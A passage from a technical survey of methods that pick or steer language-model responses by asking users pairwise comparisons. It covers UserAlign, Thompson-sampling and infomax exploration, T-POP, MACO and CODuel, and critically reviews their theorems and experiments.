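UserAlign predicts utility with a weighted sum, $u(y) = \theta\cdot\phi(y)$. The embedding $\phi(y)$ is a list of $d$ features of response $y$, and the *preference vector* $\theta$ holds one weight for each feature. The person's preference vector is unknown, but Pădurean and colleagues assume that its length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) is at most a known limit $S$, and that no two embeddings are more than 1 apart. They set $S = 3$, so the utilities of any two responses differ by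 at most 3, and a user who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the better one at most 95% of the time.

Each round has five steps:

1. The program computes the *maximum-likelihood estimate* $\hat\theta$, the permitted vector that makes the recorded choices most probable.
2. It forms a *confidence set* $\Theta$ of all permitted vectors that fit the choices almost as well.
3. It takes the response with the highest utility under $\hat\theta$ as the *favourite*, $\hat y$.
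4. For every other response, it finds the vector in the confidence set that gives that response its largest lead over the favourite. The response with the largest lead of all is the *challenger*, and that lead is the *possible gain*.
5. If the possible gain is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$, the program returns the favourite. Otherwise the person compares the favourite with the challenger, and the next round begins.

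In symbols, the possible gain is

$$B = \max_{y,\;\theta\in\Theta}\;\theta\cdot\big(\phi(y)-\phi(\hat y)\big)$$

The program stops when the person would lose at most $\varepsilon$ in utility by accepting the current favourite, provided their true preference vector is in the confidence set. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this means that under every vector in the set, the person would prefer any other response to the favourite at most 62% of the time. APOHF also pairs a favourite with a promising rival, but it chooses the rival by adding an uncertainty bonus to one estimate instead of searching a set of vectors.

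Research on decision support used this kind of rule long before language models. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a strategy that finds the recommendation with the smallest worst-case loss, asks about that recommendation and the option that would cause the loss, and stops when the loss falls to an acceptable threshold. *RIGA* (2023) points out that if the threshold is zero, the final recommendation is the person's true optimum. This holds only if the person's answers are correct. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes a practical limitation, which is that the rule bounds the loss after the questions but not the number of questions beforehand.

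### Two theorems

Pădurean and colleagues prove their theorems for a version of UserAlign with a cautious confidence set. Let $L_t(\theta)$ be the loss of a vector after $t$ comparisons, which is minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that it assigns to the person's choices. A vector of permitted length stays in the set as long as

$$L_t(\theta) \le L_t(\hat\theta_t) + \beta_t$$

with the margin

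$$\beta_t = 10d\,\ln\!\left(\frac{St}{4d}+e\right) + 2(e-2+S)\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure, 5% in the experiments. The margin comes from Lee, Yun and Jun (2023), in *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion*. They prove that the true vector stays in the set through every round with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

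The accuracy theorem says that the response $\hat y_\tau$ returned at the stopping round $\tau$ is probably almost as good as the best response $y^\star$:

$$P\big(u(y^\star)-u(\hat y_\tau)\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The possible gain is the largest lead over the favourite that any response has under any vector in the set. If the true vector is in the set, the best response's true lead is at most the possible gain, so it can't exceed $\varepsilon$ when the program stops.

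The stopping theorem limits the number of questions for a pool of $K$ responses. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\tau \le O\big(\Omega K^2\ln(\Omega K^2)\big),\qquad \Omega=\frac{S^2\kappa}{\max\{\varepsilon,\Delta\}^2}\left(d+\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 4 and grows as the Bradley-Terry curve flattens. Pădurean and colleagues define $\Delta$ as the smallest value of $u(y)-u(y')$ over all pairs of different responses. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the difference, so this smallest value is never positive, and only $\varepsilon$ matters. The theorem therefore sets no limit at $\varepsilon = 0$, which is the default in the experiments.

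The stopping theorem guarantees that the questions will end, but for larger thresholds its limit on their number is too high to be useful. With 20 responses, 64 features and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\Omega K^2$ is at least 3.9 million, and the constants in the proof raise the limit to about 1.3 billion comparisons, although the pool has only 190 pairs. Much of the excess arises because the proof limits the questions about each pair separately, ignoring information from answers about other pairs. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) guarantees identification with a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the pool, without using any features.

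### Why the guaranteed version is too slow

The margin also makes the method slow, because ruling out even the hypothesis that the person has no preference takes many comparisons. This hypothesis, represented by the zero vector, gives every response the same utility and predicts every choice with 50% probability, so each comparison adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to its loss. With 64 features, the first term of the margin is at least 640, so ruling out the zero vector would take more than 900 comparisons even if another vector predicted every choice perfectly. The logarithm in the margin also grows with $t$, and the full formula raises the number to about 3,500. With two features, ruling out the zero vector would take more than 28 comparisons based on the first term alone, and about 150 under the full formula.

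Vectors that make much worse predictions also stay in the set for a long time. Because utilities differ by at most 3, one comparison can increase the difference in loss between two vectors by at most 3. With 64 features, every permitted vector therefore stays in the set for the first 450 comparisons, even if it predicts every choice wrongly. Until then, the answers can change the favourite but not the set, and the challenger is always the response whose embedding is farthest from the favourite's. The possible gain is three times that distance. The program can ask about the same pair repeatedly.

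The experiments fit this explanation. On food questions, the guaranteed version had a win rate of 85% after 199 comparisons, while a scoring model fitted to 199 randomly chosen pairs had 93%.

Lee, Yun and Jun (2024) later derived a tighter margin in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*. With 64 features, this margin could not rule out any permitted vector in the first 86 comparisons, and it would rule out the zero vector after about 540 at the earliest. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on it in *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback*, with a method that can use either a rating or a comparison for each question. Their limits on the number of questions apply only as the accepted chance of failure approaches zero. A guarantee for ten questions and 64 features still seems far off.

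### Treating each choice as error-free

UserAlign's shortcut is to discard every vector that contradicts a choice. If the person picks $y$ over $y'$, only vectors with $\theta\cdot(\phi(y)-\phi(y'))\ge 0$ survive.

In a drawing of the dinner example, the horizontal axis is quickness and the vertical axis is heat. Each preference vector is an arrow from the origin, and the person's arrow points at 45°. The line for a pair of dishes passes through the origin at right angles to the difference between their embeddings, and the person's choice determines which side of the line the program discards.

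Suppose that vectors can be at most 2 long and that the program starts with the roast as its favourite, since it has no data yet. If the person always picks the dish with the higher utility, the session goes like this:

| Question | Possible gain before asking | Choice | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roast or curry | 2.83 | Curry | −45° to 135° |
| Curry or stew | 0.71 | Curry | −45° to 90° |
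| Curry or pasta bake | 0.71 | Curry | −27° to 90° |

After the first answer, the stew and the pasta bake tie as challengers, and in the table the stew goes first. After three answers, the curry has the highest utility in every remaining direction, so the possible gain is zero and the program stops. It has learned little about the person's weights. The remaining directions span 117°, and the person could care only about heat or mostly about speed, but the curry is best either way.

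### What one mistaken click does

This person picks the stew over the curry 38% of the time. If they do so at the second question, the program discards every direction below 90°, including the true one at 45°. The stew is best in all the remaining directions, from 90° to 135°, so the possible gain is zero and the program returns the stew after two questions.

The person gets the curry only if all three choices are right, which has a probability of $0.88\times0.62\times0.82$, or 45%. A knockout among the four dishes also takes three questions but returns the curry 56% of the time, averaged over the possible pairings, because the curry has to win only two matches. The gap can be larger in a bigger pool, because a response that becomes the favourite early must win every later comparison, whereas in a knockout among 20 it needs at most five wins.

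A response that has won several comparisons can stay the favourite after one loss, because $\hat\theta$ is estimated from all the choices together. The program may then ask about the losing pair again. If the person reverses their choice, every vector that scores the two responses differently contradicts one of the two answers.

When no vector remains, the program uses a set containing only $\hat\theta$. The favourite is the best response under $\hat\theta$, so the possible gain is zero and the session ends. (Strictly, the zero vector never contradicts a choice, but if only that vector is left, the possible gain is also zero.) An answer that reveals an earlier mistake can therefore end the session just when another question would be most useful.

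The accuracy theorem doesn't cover the shortcut. The theorem relies on a 95% chance that the true vector stays in the set, but with the shortcut, the vector stays only if every choice agrees with it. Keeping that chance at 95% over 19 comparisons would require each choice to be right 99.7% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time would answer ten questions without a mistake only 11% of the time.

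Pădurean and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume users choose without error in short sessions about one task, where their preferences are typically clear and stable. The finding that the participants repeated 68% of their choices after three days suggests otherwise, although people may be more consistent within a single session. A better defence is that people mostly make mistakes between responses of similar utility, where choosing the worse one makes little difference.

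Marketing researchers have used the same shortcut in conjoint analysis, which estimates how much customers value each feature of a product. Toubia, Hauser and Simester proposed choosing questions that quickly shrink the set of weights consistent with a customer's answers. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* warns that errors propagate through such methods, and *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* notes that these methods perform worse when people make many errors.

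A gentler alternative keeps the favourite and the challenger but lowers the weight of a contradicted vector instead of discarding it. In the dinner example, the mistaken choice of the stew would multiply the weight of the true vector by 0.38 instead of by zero, and later answers could restore it. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, test a method of this kind. They replace the worst-case lead of $y$ over $x$ with an average over a sample $W$ of plausible vectors:

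$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{\theta\in W}\max\{0,\;u_\theta(y)-u_\theta(x)\}$$

They compared the gentler update with strict elimination on 50 random problems. A simulated user valued combinations of items on five criteria and answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. Elimination stopped sooner, but its recommendation was worth at most 90% of the best possible one in three quarters of the problems, and never more than 94%. With the gentler update, the recommendation was worth at least 95% of the best possible one in three quarters of the problems from the sixth question onwards.

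These users were unusually simple, since each cared about only one criterion, and the problems had five weights instead of 64. Even so, the result is a good reason to try the gentler update on response pools, because it would take only a few more questions and would make one wrong click matter much less.

### Certainty takes as many questions as a tournament

With four dishes and two features, UserAlign needed three comparisons, as many as a knockout. When a pool has 20 responses with 64 features each, every possible ranking of them usually fits some preference vector. Elimination can then infer that the curry beats the soup if the curry beat the stew and the stew beat the soup, but it can't rule out a response that has never lost. To be certain that the favourite is best, the program needs every other response to lose at least once, which takes 19 comparisons, again as many as a knockout.

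The embedding saves questions only if the person accepts a response that is nearly the best. Because preference vectors have limited length, responses with similar embeddings have similar utilities. With $S = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the program can ignore any response whose embedding is within 1/6 of the favourite's.

### Tests with simulated users

Pădurean and colleagues tested UserAlign in five domains. In the simplest, GPT-4o wrote 20 responses to each of ten food questions and rated how spicy and how plant-based each dish was. These two ratings were the features, and the simulated users had randomly drawn preference vectors. Some users always chose the response with the higher utility. Others followed the Bradley-Terry model, under which a user picks the worse of two responses 27% of the time when the utilities differ by 1. UserAlign did better than the other practical methods with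 both kinds of user. This suggests that the shortcut can work even when users make errors, at least when there are two features and the true utility is a weighted sum of them.

The other four domains used general-purpose embeddings, with 64 features for questions about food, travel and general topics, and 512 for images. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, with instructions to choose as a described persona would. Food, travel and images had ten prompts each, and the general domain had 100 questions from an existing dataset. Each prompt was tested with three personas.

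The table gives win rates against the model's temperature-0 response, with the number of comparisons in brackets. "Random pairs" fits the same weighted sum to choices between randomly selected responses.

| Domain | Pool size | UserAlign, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | UserAlign, $\varepsilon=0$ | Random pairs | Guaranteed version | Random response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 20 | 100% (11.4) | 98.7% (19.1) | 90.0% (20) | 84.7% (199) | 54.0% |
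| Travel | 20 | 94.7% (11.6) | 100% (20.7) | 85.3% (20) | 76.7% (199) | 58.7% |
| Images | 40 | 86.0% (34.1) | 94.7% (49.3) | 84.0% (50) | 59.3% (199) | 40.7% |
| General | 20 | 84.8% (5.0) | 96.3% (21.1) | 81.6% (20) | 72.5% (199) | 51.7% |

UserAlign makes better use of comparisons than random pairs do. On the general questions, it had a higher win rate after 5 comparisons than random pairs had after 20. On images, it had an advantage only in longer sessions. In the shorter sessions at $\varepsilon = 1$, it used 7.6 comparisons to reach a win rate of 65.3%, and random pairs reached the same rate with 5.

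At $\varepsilon = 0$, however, UserAlign needed about as many comparisons as a knockout would for the text pools, and ten more for the images. Pădurean and colleagues did not test a knockout, so their results don't show that UserAlign beats the simplest alternative.

The simulated users also suit the shortcut, because GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature 0 and would nearly always repeat its answer to the same question. Food, travel and images each had only 30 combinations of prompt and persona, and the researchers ran each combination five times. Their standard errors treat the 150 runs as independent, so they understate the uncertainty in the results for new users. The 300 combinations in the general domain are stronger evidence.

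The win rate is also a lenient measure. On food questions, a random response beat the baseline 54% of the time, so about 11 of the 20 responses would have counted as a success. In a more demanding head-to-head test, the simulated users preferred UserAlign's final response to the one from random pairs 87% to 97% of the time, with both methods using similar numbers of comparisons.

### Different pools and 1,000 candidates

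In the main tests, half of each pool came from the plain prompt. For food, travel and images, the model produced the other half by listing interests that different people might have and writing a response for each. In the general domain, the interests came from the dataset. In one example, the user was a persona who eats only plants and avoids spicy food. Of the ten plain responses to "What should I cook for dinner tonight?", nine were chicken dishes, two of them identical, and one was a shrimp pasta. But the responses written for particular interests included a vegetable risotto.

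UserAlign also outperformed random pairs on pools without steering. But the baseline in these tests came from the same model and the same plain prompt, so a win doesn't show that the chosen response suits the user. For example, a persona who eats only plants might prefer one chicken dish to another, and the win rate would count this as a success.

Pădurean and colleagues also tried pools of 1,000 responses to the food questions. UserAlign's win rate was 86.7% after 5 comparisons, 90.7% after 10 and 96.7% after 20, compared with 72.0%, 76.0% and 82.7% for random pairs. They conclude that the method scales to large pools without requiring more effort from the user.

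A much simpler rule that ignores the embeddings might do as well on this measure. The program would compare the current winner with a random new response each time and keep whichever the user prefers. After $t$ comparisons, a consistent user has the best of $t+1$ random responses. If the share of responses that beat the baseline is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across users, the expected win rate is $(t+1)/(t+2)$, which is 86%, 92% and 95% after 5, 10 and 20 comparisons. Under this assumption, a random response would beat the baseline 50% of the time on average, close to the 52% in the test. UserAlign's results are about what one might expect from this rule, so they show that a user can beat the baseline quickly, but not that UserAlign can find the best of 1,000 responses in 20 questions.

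### Tests with people

The most important evidence comes from the study with real users. Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant received a food question or an image prompt and made a fixed number of comparisons, chosen either by UserAlign or at random. Half followed their own preferences, and the other half played a persona. Afterwards, each participant compared the selected responses with the temperature-0 baseline, without knowing which method had selected them. The table gives the win rates.

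| Domain and condition | Comparisons | UserAlign | Random pairs | Random response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, own preferences | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% | 43.8% |
| Food, own preferences | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
| Food, persona | 10 | 89.2% | 78.3% | 44.2% |
| Images, own preferences | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% | 42.3% |
| Images, own preferences | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 42.3% |
| Images, persona | 20 | 90.0% | 81.5% | 46.9% |

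Asking people questions made a large difference even when the program chose the pairs at random. For participants with their own food preferences, asking about ten random pairs raised the win rate by 33 percentage points over a random response, and UserAlign added another 9 points.

The evidence for UserAlign's advantage over random pairs is weaker, because each combination of domain, condition and method had only 120 participants. In the longer sessions, the advantage averages 7.9 points across both domains and both conditions (95% confidence interval about 3 to 13). For participants who followed their own preferences, it is 6.2 points (about −1 to 13). UserAlign probably helps these users as well, but the interval includes zero, so it may make no difference to them.

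Participants judged the final responses immediately after the comparisons. UserAlign shows its leading response repeatedly, so some people may have picked it at the end partly because they had already picked it several times. Participants were also paid to answer an assigned question and didn't have to act on the response they chose. Someone with a real decision to make might choose more carefully or lose patience sooner.

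The study did not test the stopping rule with people because every session had a fixed length. When UserAlign had no viable challenger left, it compared the favourite with a random response and continued. In ordinary use it would have stopped there, even if a mistaken click had ruled out the remaining challengers.

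## Reusing feedback across questions and users

Someone who answers ten questions about tonight's dinner reveals tastes that probably still hold tomorrow. UserAlign doesn't reuse these answers, because it starts each session with no data about the user. A program that stores the choices can use them for the same person's next question, which only requires that their tastes carry over between requests, or for other people's questions, which requires that people's tastes resemble each other. It can also use them to train the language model, which builds the result into the model for every later user.

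### A scoring model for prompts nobody has compared

In the founding experiment, Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether well-chosen comparisons on some prompts lead to better responses on others. In each round, the program took 32 prompts from a public collection of requests to an AI assistant. For each prompt, it sampled 100 responses from Gemini Nano, a small Google model whose weights stayed fixed, and selected two. A simulated user compared the two responses in each pair, and the program updated its scoring model before the next round. The scoring model was a network with two layers of 128 units. Its input was the numbers that Gemini Nano computes to represent a prompt and response, so one network could score responses to every prompt.

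The test used 2,048 new prompts. For each one, the scoring model rated 100 fresh responses, and the simulated user gave the probability of preferring the highest-scoring one to a single ordinary response. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. This is best-of-N with a scoring model learned from earlier feedback, so choosing a response to a new prompt requires no further feedback.

The simulated user was a reward model built on Gemini Pro. It agreed with real people's choices in about 75% of the comparisons held out from its training. Dwaracherla and colleagues chose Gemini Pro, which is much larger than Gemini Nano, so that the simulated preferences would be too complex for the small scoring model to reproduce exactly.

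### Four rules for choosing the pair

*Passive exploration* samples two different responses from the language model and shows them, without using anything learned so far. Developers usually collect comparisons for training this way.

*Boltzmann exploration* predicts the utility of each of the 100 responses, then samples two using the formula that language models use to sample tokens, with predicted utilities in place of token scores. Low temperatures, at which the two responses sampled are nearly always those with the highest current predictions, worked best in the experiment.

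The other two rules also use the uncertainty of the predictions. They replace the single network with an *ensemble* of ten, all trained on the same choices but starting from different random weights. A penalty for moving away from those starting weights keeps the ten from becoming alike. The networks agree where the choices provide enough evidence, and their disagreement elsewhere shows how much the program still has to learn.

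For each of the 4,950 pairs, *Infomax* uses different networks in the ensemble to compute the probability that the user prefers the first response. It then shows the pair for which this probability varies most between networks.

*Double Thompson sampling* looks for two responses that could each be the best:

1. Pick one of the ten networks at random and take the response it ranks first.
2. Pick a network at random again and take the response that this one ranks first.
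3. If both picks are the same response, repeat step 2. After 30 failed attempts, take a random response as the second.

NDB-TS, the Thompson sampling algorithm of Verma and colleagues, draws a separate random number for each response. Drawing a whole network instead keeps the predictions for related responses consistent, so a network that gives one spicy dish a high score will probably give the others high scores too.

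The dinner example shows how infomax and double Thompson sampling can differ. Suppose an ensemble of four networks predicts these utilities:

| Response | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stew | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Pasta bake | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Roast | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

All four networks rank either the curry or the stew first, so double Thompson sampling compares those two. Infomax compares the pasta bake with the roast because the networks disagree most about that pair. Two networks give the pasta bake an 88% chance of winning and the other two give it 12%, whereas for curry against stew the probabilities are only 62% and 38%. The answer would settle that disagreement, but it wouldn't help the program choose a dinner because neither dish is any network's first choice.

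Infomax had a high win rate early in the experiment but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it wasted effort on responses the program would never return. At the start, the networks' predictions differ on almost everything, so nearly any informative answer also improves the ranking of good responses. Once the program can roughly identify good responses, much of the remaining disagreement can be about the ones it would not choose. This explanation fits the timing, but they did not test it separately.

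### A tenth of the comparisons

Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rate in the experiment, averaged over five runs. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the win rate that passive exploration had after 30,000. Boltzmann exploration, the best rule without uncertainty estimates, also did much worse than double Thompson sampling. In Lin and colleagues' much smaller test, APOHF did better than double Thompson sampling, so the ranking of the best rules may depend on the setting.

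One prompt shows what the uncertainty estimates do. The simulated user preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. During training, the ensemble's average prediction sometimes ranked the wrong response higher, but its range of plausible values still included the right answer, and later choices corrected the average. The single network used with Boltzmann exploration ranked the wrong response higher after 40,000 comparisons. A program that shows only the responses it currently rates highest may never collect the evidence needed to correct its ratings.

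The win rates of all four rules levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the scoring network, which limits how much it can learn from feedback. They also think their plots suggest, though not conclusively, that the saving grows with the amount of feedback, and they speculate that billions of interactions could bring a saving of several orders of magnitude.

### Whose taste the scoring model learns

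A tenth of 30,000 comparisons is 3,000, or 300 sessions of ten questions, so a scoring model like this needs choices from many people. The simulated user resembles a group of people. When it compared the same two responses twice, it made the same choice only 62% of the time on average. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret this as disagreement between raters, since they think a single rater would be unlikely to contradict themselves so often.

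The noise alone is weak evidence for that interpretation, because participants in the ChatGPT study contradicted themselves almost as often. A better reason is that the reward model learned from many people's comparisons, so its scores describe what those people have in common. It is also simpler than a real crowd, because its disagreement is random and includes no minority that reliably prefers short answers or spicy food. The tenfold saving therefore applies to learning a good general ranking. Such a ranking could remove badly written recipes for the person in the dinner example, but it would not show that they prefer a curry to a roast.

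### Using the choices to train the model

The same group at Google DeepMind later reported another large reduction in the feedback needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 simulated choices to match the win rate that standard training reached with 200,000. Their method updates the weights of the language model, a version of Google's Gemma with 9 billion weights, so it does not choose among a fixed model's responses.

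For each prompt, the program samples 16 responses from the current model and shows the simulated user two of them. After every 64 choices, it updates the reward model and then the language model. The update makes a response $y$ more or less likely according to the signal

$$P(y \succ y') - \frac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $P$ is the reward model's prediction that $y$ beats the other response $y'$. If the prediction is 80%, the winner's signal is 0.3 and the loser's is −0.3, before adding the small positive number $\epsilon$ to both. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed, and Asghari and colleagues found that this small addition prevented the collapse.

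The program uses the infomax rule and an ensemble of 100 networks to pick pairs of responses. In one example, the task was to judge whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The program rejected the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and selected "positive" and "Neutral."

Asghari and colleagues chose the rule that had fallen behind in the earlier experiment, possibly because the language model now changes as it learns. It gradually stops writing responses that score badly, so fewer comparisons are wasted on them. They did not include double Thompson sampling among their alternatives, so it could be the better rule here too.

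Choosing the pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. A version that updated both models continuously but compared two random responses out of the 16 was much better than the standard method, which collects all its choices between responses from the original model before training starts. A program with a fixed model cannot gain anything from continuous updates.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices under the new method would match a billion under the standard one, a 1,000-fold gain. They fitted a curve to each method's win rates and extended it, and a billion choices is 5,000 times as many as the experiment had. The measured gain was tenfold at 20,000 choices, so the projection implies that each doubling of the new method's data matches a 4.5-fold increase in the standard method's. If the true factor were 3.9, the gain at a million choices would be about 430-fold.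 The measured tenfold gain is strong evidence that the method works with simulated users, but the projected gain could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Steering the next response

One person's choices cannot train a model with billions of weights, but they can influence how a fixed model writes. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, use a small network, trained only on one user's choices, to adjust the sampling of every token. If $y$ is the text so far and $v$ a possible next token, the program scores $v$ by

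$$\pi(v \mid y) + \omega\, r(y,v)$$

where $\pi$ is the fixed model's probability for the token, $r$ is the small network's predicted utility for the text with that token added, and $\omega$ sets how strongly the user's preferences count. The program considers the 40 tokens that the model finds most likely.

The program writes two responses to each question in parallel. For one, it always takes the token with the highest score. For the other, it adds an uncertainty bonus like APOHF's, which steers the text towards wording for which the network's predictions are uncertain. The user picks one of the finished responses, and the program retrains the network before the next question, so the feedback already helps there. The program needs no pool of candidates because it writes only the two responses it shows.

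Steering can also change the model's output distribution more than selection can. Best-of-100 makes a response at most 100 times as likely, whereas making each of 100 tokens 10% more likely multiplies the probability of the whole response by about 14,000. Steering can therefore produce a response that no pool of reasonable size would contain, but it also allows more over-optimisation. Qu and colleagues got the best results with $\omega$ near 1, and response quality declined at 2 and 5.

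In T-POP's main tests, GPT-4o simulated users who each wanted one kind of text (creative, verbose, concise or uplifting). A separate reward model scored the responses. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, T-POP's average score was 14.7% higher than that of Amulet, the strongest alternative. Almost all of that lead came from two of the models; on the third, Llama-3.1-8B, T-POP scored 0.535 and Amulet 0.5325. Most of T-POP's improvement came in the first 20 comparisons, and its scores peaked after 40 to 60.

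With GPT-4o as the judge, T-POP's responses beat the unmodified model's 94.2% of the time. However, a prompt that described the preference, without any comparisons, averaged about 89%, and for concise text the two methods tied at 88%. A person who knows they want short answers can say so. The harder case is a person whose taste is difficult to put into words, and simulating a user with a one-word preference is a poor test of it.

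Qu and colleagues also tested the network with deliberately wrong choices. When they reversed 30% of the simulated choices at random, the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649, which they take as a sign of robustness. An untrained network scored 0.451. But with about half of the choices reversed, the score was still 0.610, so the network kept more than three quarters of its gain even though choices that are right half the time contain no information about the user. Unless this was a lucky run, much of the gain in this test came from something other than learning what the user preferred.

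### One user on several devices

A person's feedback may also be spread across devices. Dai, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection*, propose MACO, a method for someone who uses a language model on a phone, a tablet and a laptop. These devices are the "agents" in the title. Each has its own pool of responses, but they all estimate the same preference vector because they serve the same person.

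The user gives each response a satisfaction score instead of comparing two. The method works in phases:

1. Each device checks which directions in the embedding its remaining responses cover poorly, and reports these to a central server.
2. The server picks a *key term* for each of these directions, such as "humorous tone", and the device asks the user about it.
3. The device shows responses and collects scores, then sends totals to the server instead of the individual scores.
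4. The server estimates one preference vector from all the totals and returns it. Each device drops any response whose predicted utility is more than a set margin below the best. For four devices, the margin is 0.5 in the first phase and halves in each later one.

Key-term questions can save effort because a single answer applies to many responses. If the devices have shown only mild dishes, asking "Do you like hot food?" is quicker than finding a spicy dish for the user to rate. The program asks these questions only when the responses don't cover enough of the user's possible preferences.

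Dai and colleagues prove that the total regret over $T$ rounds on $M$ devices with $d$ features is of order $\sqrt{dMT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with $M\sqrt{dT}$ if each device learns alone. With four devices, pooling would halve the regret. In tests with simulated preferences, MACO's regret was at least 8.29% below that of the best of seven alternatives. The gap was much larger on a dataset of responses in different styles, where MACO's total regret across four devices was 39 after 1,000 rounds each, compared with 238 for the best alternative.

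These results are only weak evidence that pooling helps. The alternatives ran separately on each device, so none of them had the combined data. If regret grew as in the bound, it would double from four devices to sixteen, but in the same test it almost quadrupled, from 39 to 153. Regret per device hardly changed, so the feedback from twelve more devices brought almost no benefit. MACO's lead may come mainly from how it eliminates responses. A thousand scores per device is also far more than anyone would give to find one response.

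Dai and colleagues suggest that a platform could treat a group of similar users like the devices of one user. The method would then assume that everyone in the group shares one preference vector, which is a much stronger assumption than that one person has the same tastes on their phone and laptop.

### Starting from what earlier users preferred

A new user has no history, so before the first question the program can use only data from other people. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies this case with a method called CODuel and a test dataset called TutorDuel.

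A tutoring program has six personas: a rigorous prover, a tutor who works through examples, a guide who asks leading questions, one who explains by analogy, a writer of short cheat-sheets and a patient step-by-step coach. Each student asks 24 questions and then leaves. For each question, the program picks two personas, shows the student both answers and records which one they prefer.

CODuel only has to generate those two answers, because its features describe the persona and the question, which are known in advance. Six of the seven features identify the persona, and the seventh is another model's rating of how well that persona's style suits the question. The methods in earlier sections choose between finished texts, so they have to generate the whole pool before they can compute an embedding. For a pool of 100, that means generating 50 times as many responses as CODuel does. The disadvantage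 of CODuel is that it cannot detect when a persona writes a bad answer, or choose the best of several answers in the same style.

CODuel estimates each student's preferences from earlier students' sessions and the student's own choices. After each completed session, it updates a statistical description of the students so far, made up of groups with typical preferences and a spread around each. The estimate for a new student starts from this description, and each choice the student makes shifts it towards the groups that would have made the same choice. The description always includes a very broad group for students unlike any seen before. After $n$ sessions, this group has a weight of at least $20/(20+n)$, which is 50% after 20 sessions and about 5% after 350.

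Even a perfect program has some regret here, because it must show two different personas. Puech and colleagues therefore subtract this unavoidable part, $G$, and report

$$100 \times \frac{R_{\text{random}} - R}{R_{\text{random}} - G}$$

where $R$ is the method's regret and $R_{\text{random}}$ is that of random pairs. Random pairs score 0, and a program that always shows the student's two favourites scores 100.

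The method was tested on three groups of 350 simulated students. Each student in the first group has one of eight written profiles, such as an engineer with a deadline. Students in the second have different combinations of seven traits, and those in the third also have quirks such as disliking numbered lists.

| Method | Eight profiles | Trait combinations | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two personas for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
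| CODuel without earlier students | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| CoLSTIM (learns each student alone) | 33 | 28 | 28 |
| COLDB (pools similar students) | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| HierTS (starts from the average student) | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best possible with CODuel's features | 85 | 81 | 82 |

CODuel has 44% to 48% less avoidable regret than choosing pairs at random. Compared with the version that doesn't use earlier students' feedback, its avoidable regret is 14% to 16% lower over the first quarter of arrivals and 27% to 31% lower over the last quarter. The last row of the table comes from a search with full knowledge of each student's preferences, so a real program can't be expected to match it.

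The students are played by a language model, GPT-6 Luna, working from written profiles. Two of the researchers judged 204 of the same comparisons on behalf of the described students. The model agreed with them 74% and 73% of the time, and they agreed with each other 70% of the time. The simulation is therefore about as good as a person at guessing what a described student would prefer. CODuel also came first again when a different model played the students. Neither result shows that real students differ from one another in the way the profiles do, and how they differ determines how much one student's choices reveal about the next student's.

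### When sharing helps and when it misleads

Using data from earlier students can make results worse, as HierTS shows. HierTS starts each student from an estimate of the average student's preferences. It scored about 10 points more than CODuel did without data from earlier students on the two groups with mixed traits, but 7 points less on the eight profiles. Preferences that all students shared accounted for 13% of the variation in utilities in the mixed groups and only 7% among the profiles, so the average student was a less useful starting point for the profiles. Puech and colleagues also suspect that starting from the average pulled the estimates towards preferences that fitted students badly.

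This pull is stronger when the program's model assumes that users are more alike. Suppose that earlier users preferred the roast to the curry by an average utility difference of 2, and that the program models this difference as normally distributed across users with standard deviation $s$. If a new user picks the curry over the roast every time, the program's most probable estimate under the Bradley-Terry model reaches a tie between the two dishes after $4/s^2$ choices. That takes one choice if $s$ is 2, and 16 if $s$ is 0.5.

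Puech and colleagues found the same effect. Replacing the groups with a single, much too narrow one raised CODuel's avoidable regret by 9% to 30%. But a single group with a realistic spread did as well as several groups on the students they used to develop the method. Sorting people into types therefore seems to matter less than knowing how much they differ.

Learning from earlier users helps more when users fall into only a few types. In a numerical simulation with two types of user, it removed 76% to 85% of the avoidable regret that remained when the program learned each user's preferences separately. The reduction was 33% to 64% with eight types, and 24% to 28% when preferences varied smoothly around an average.

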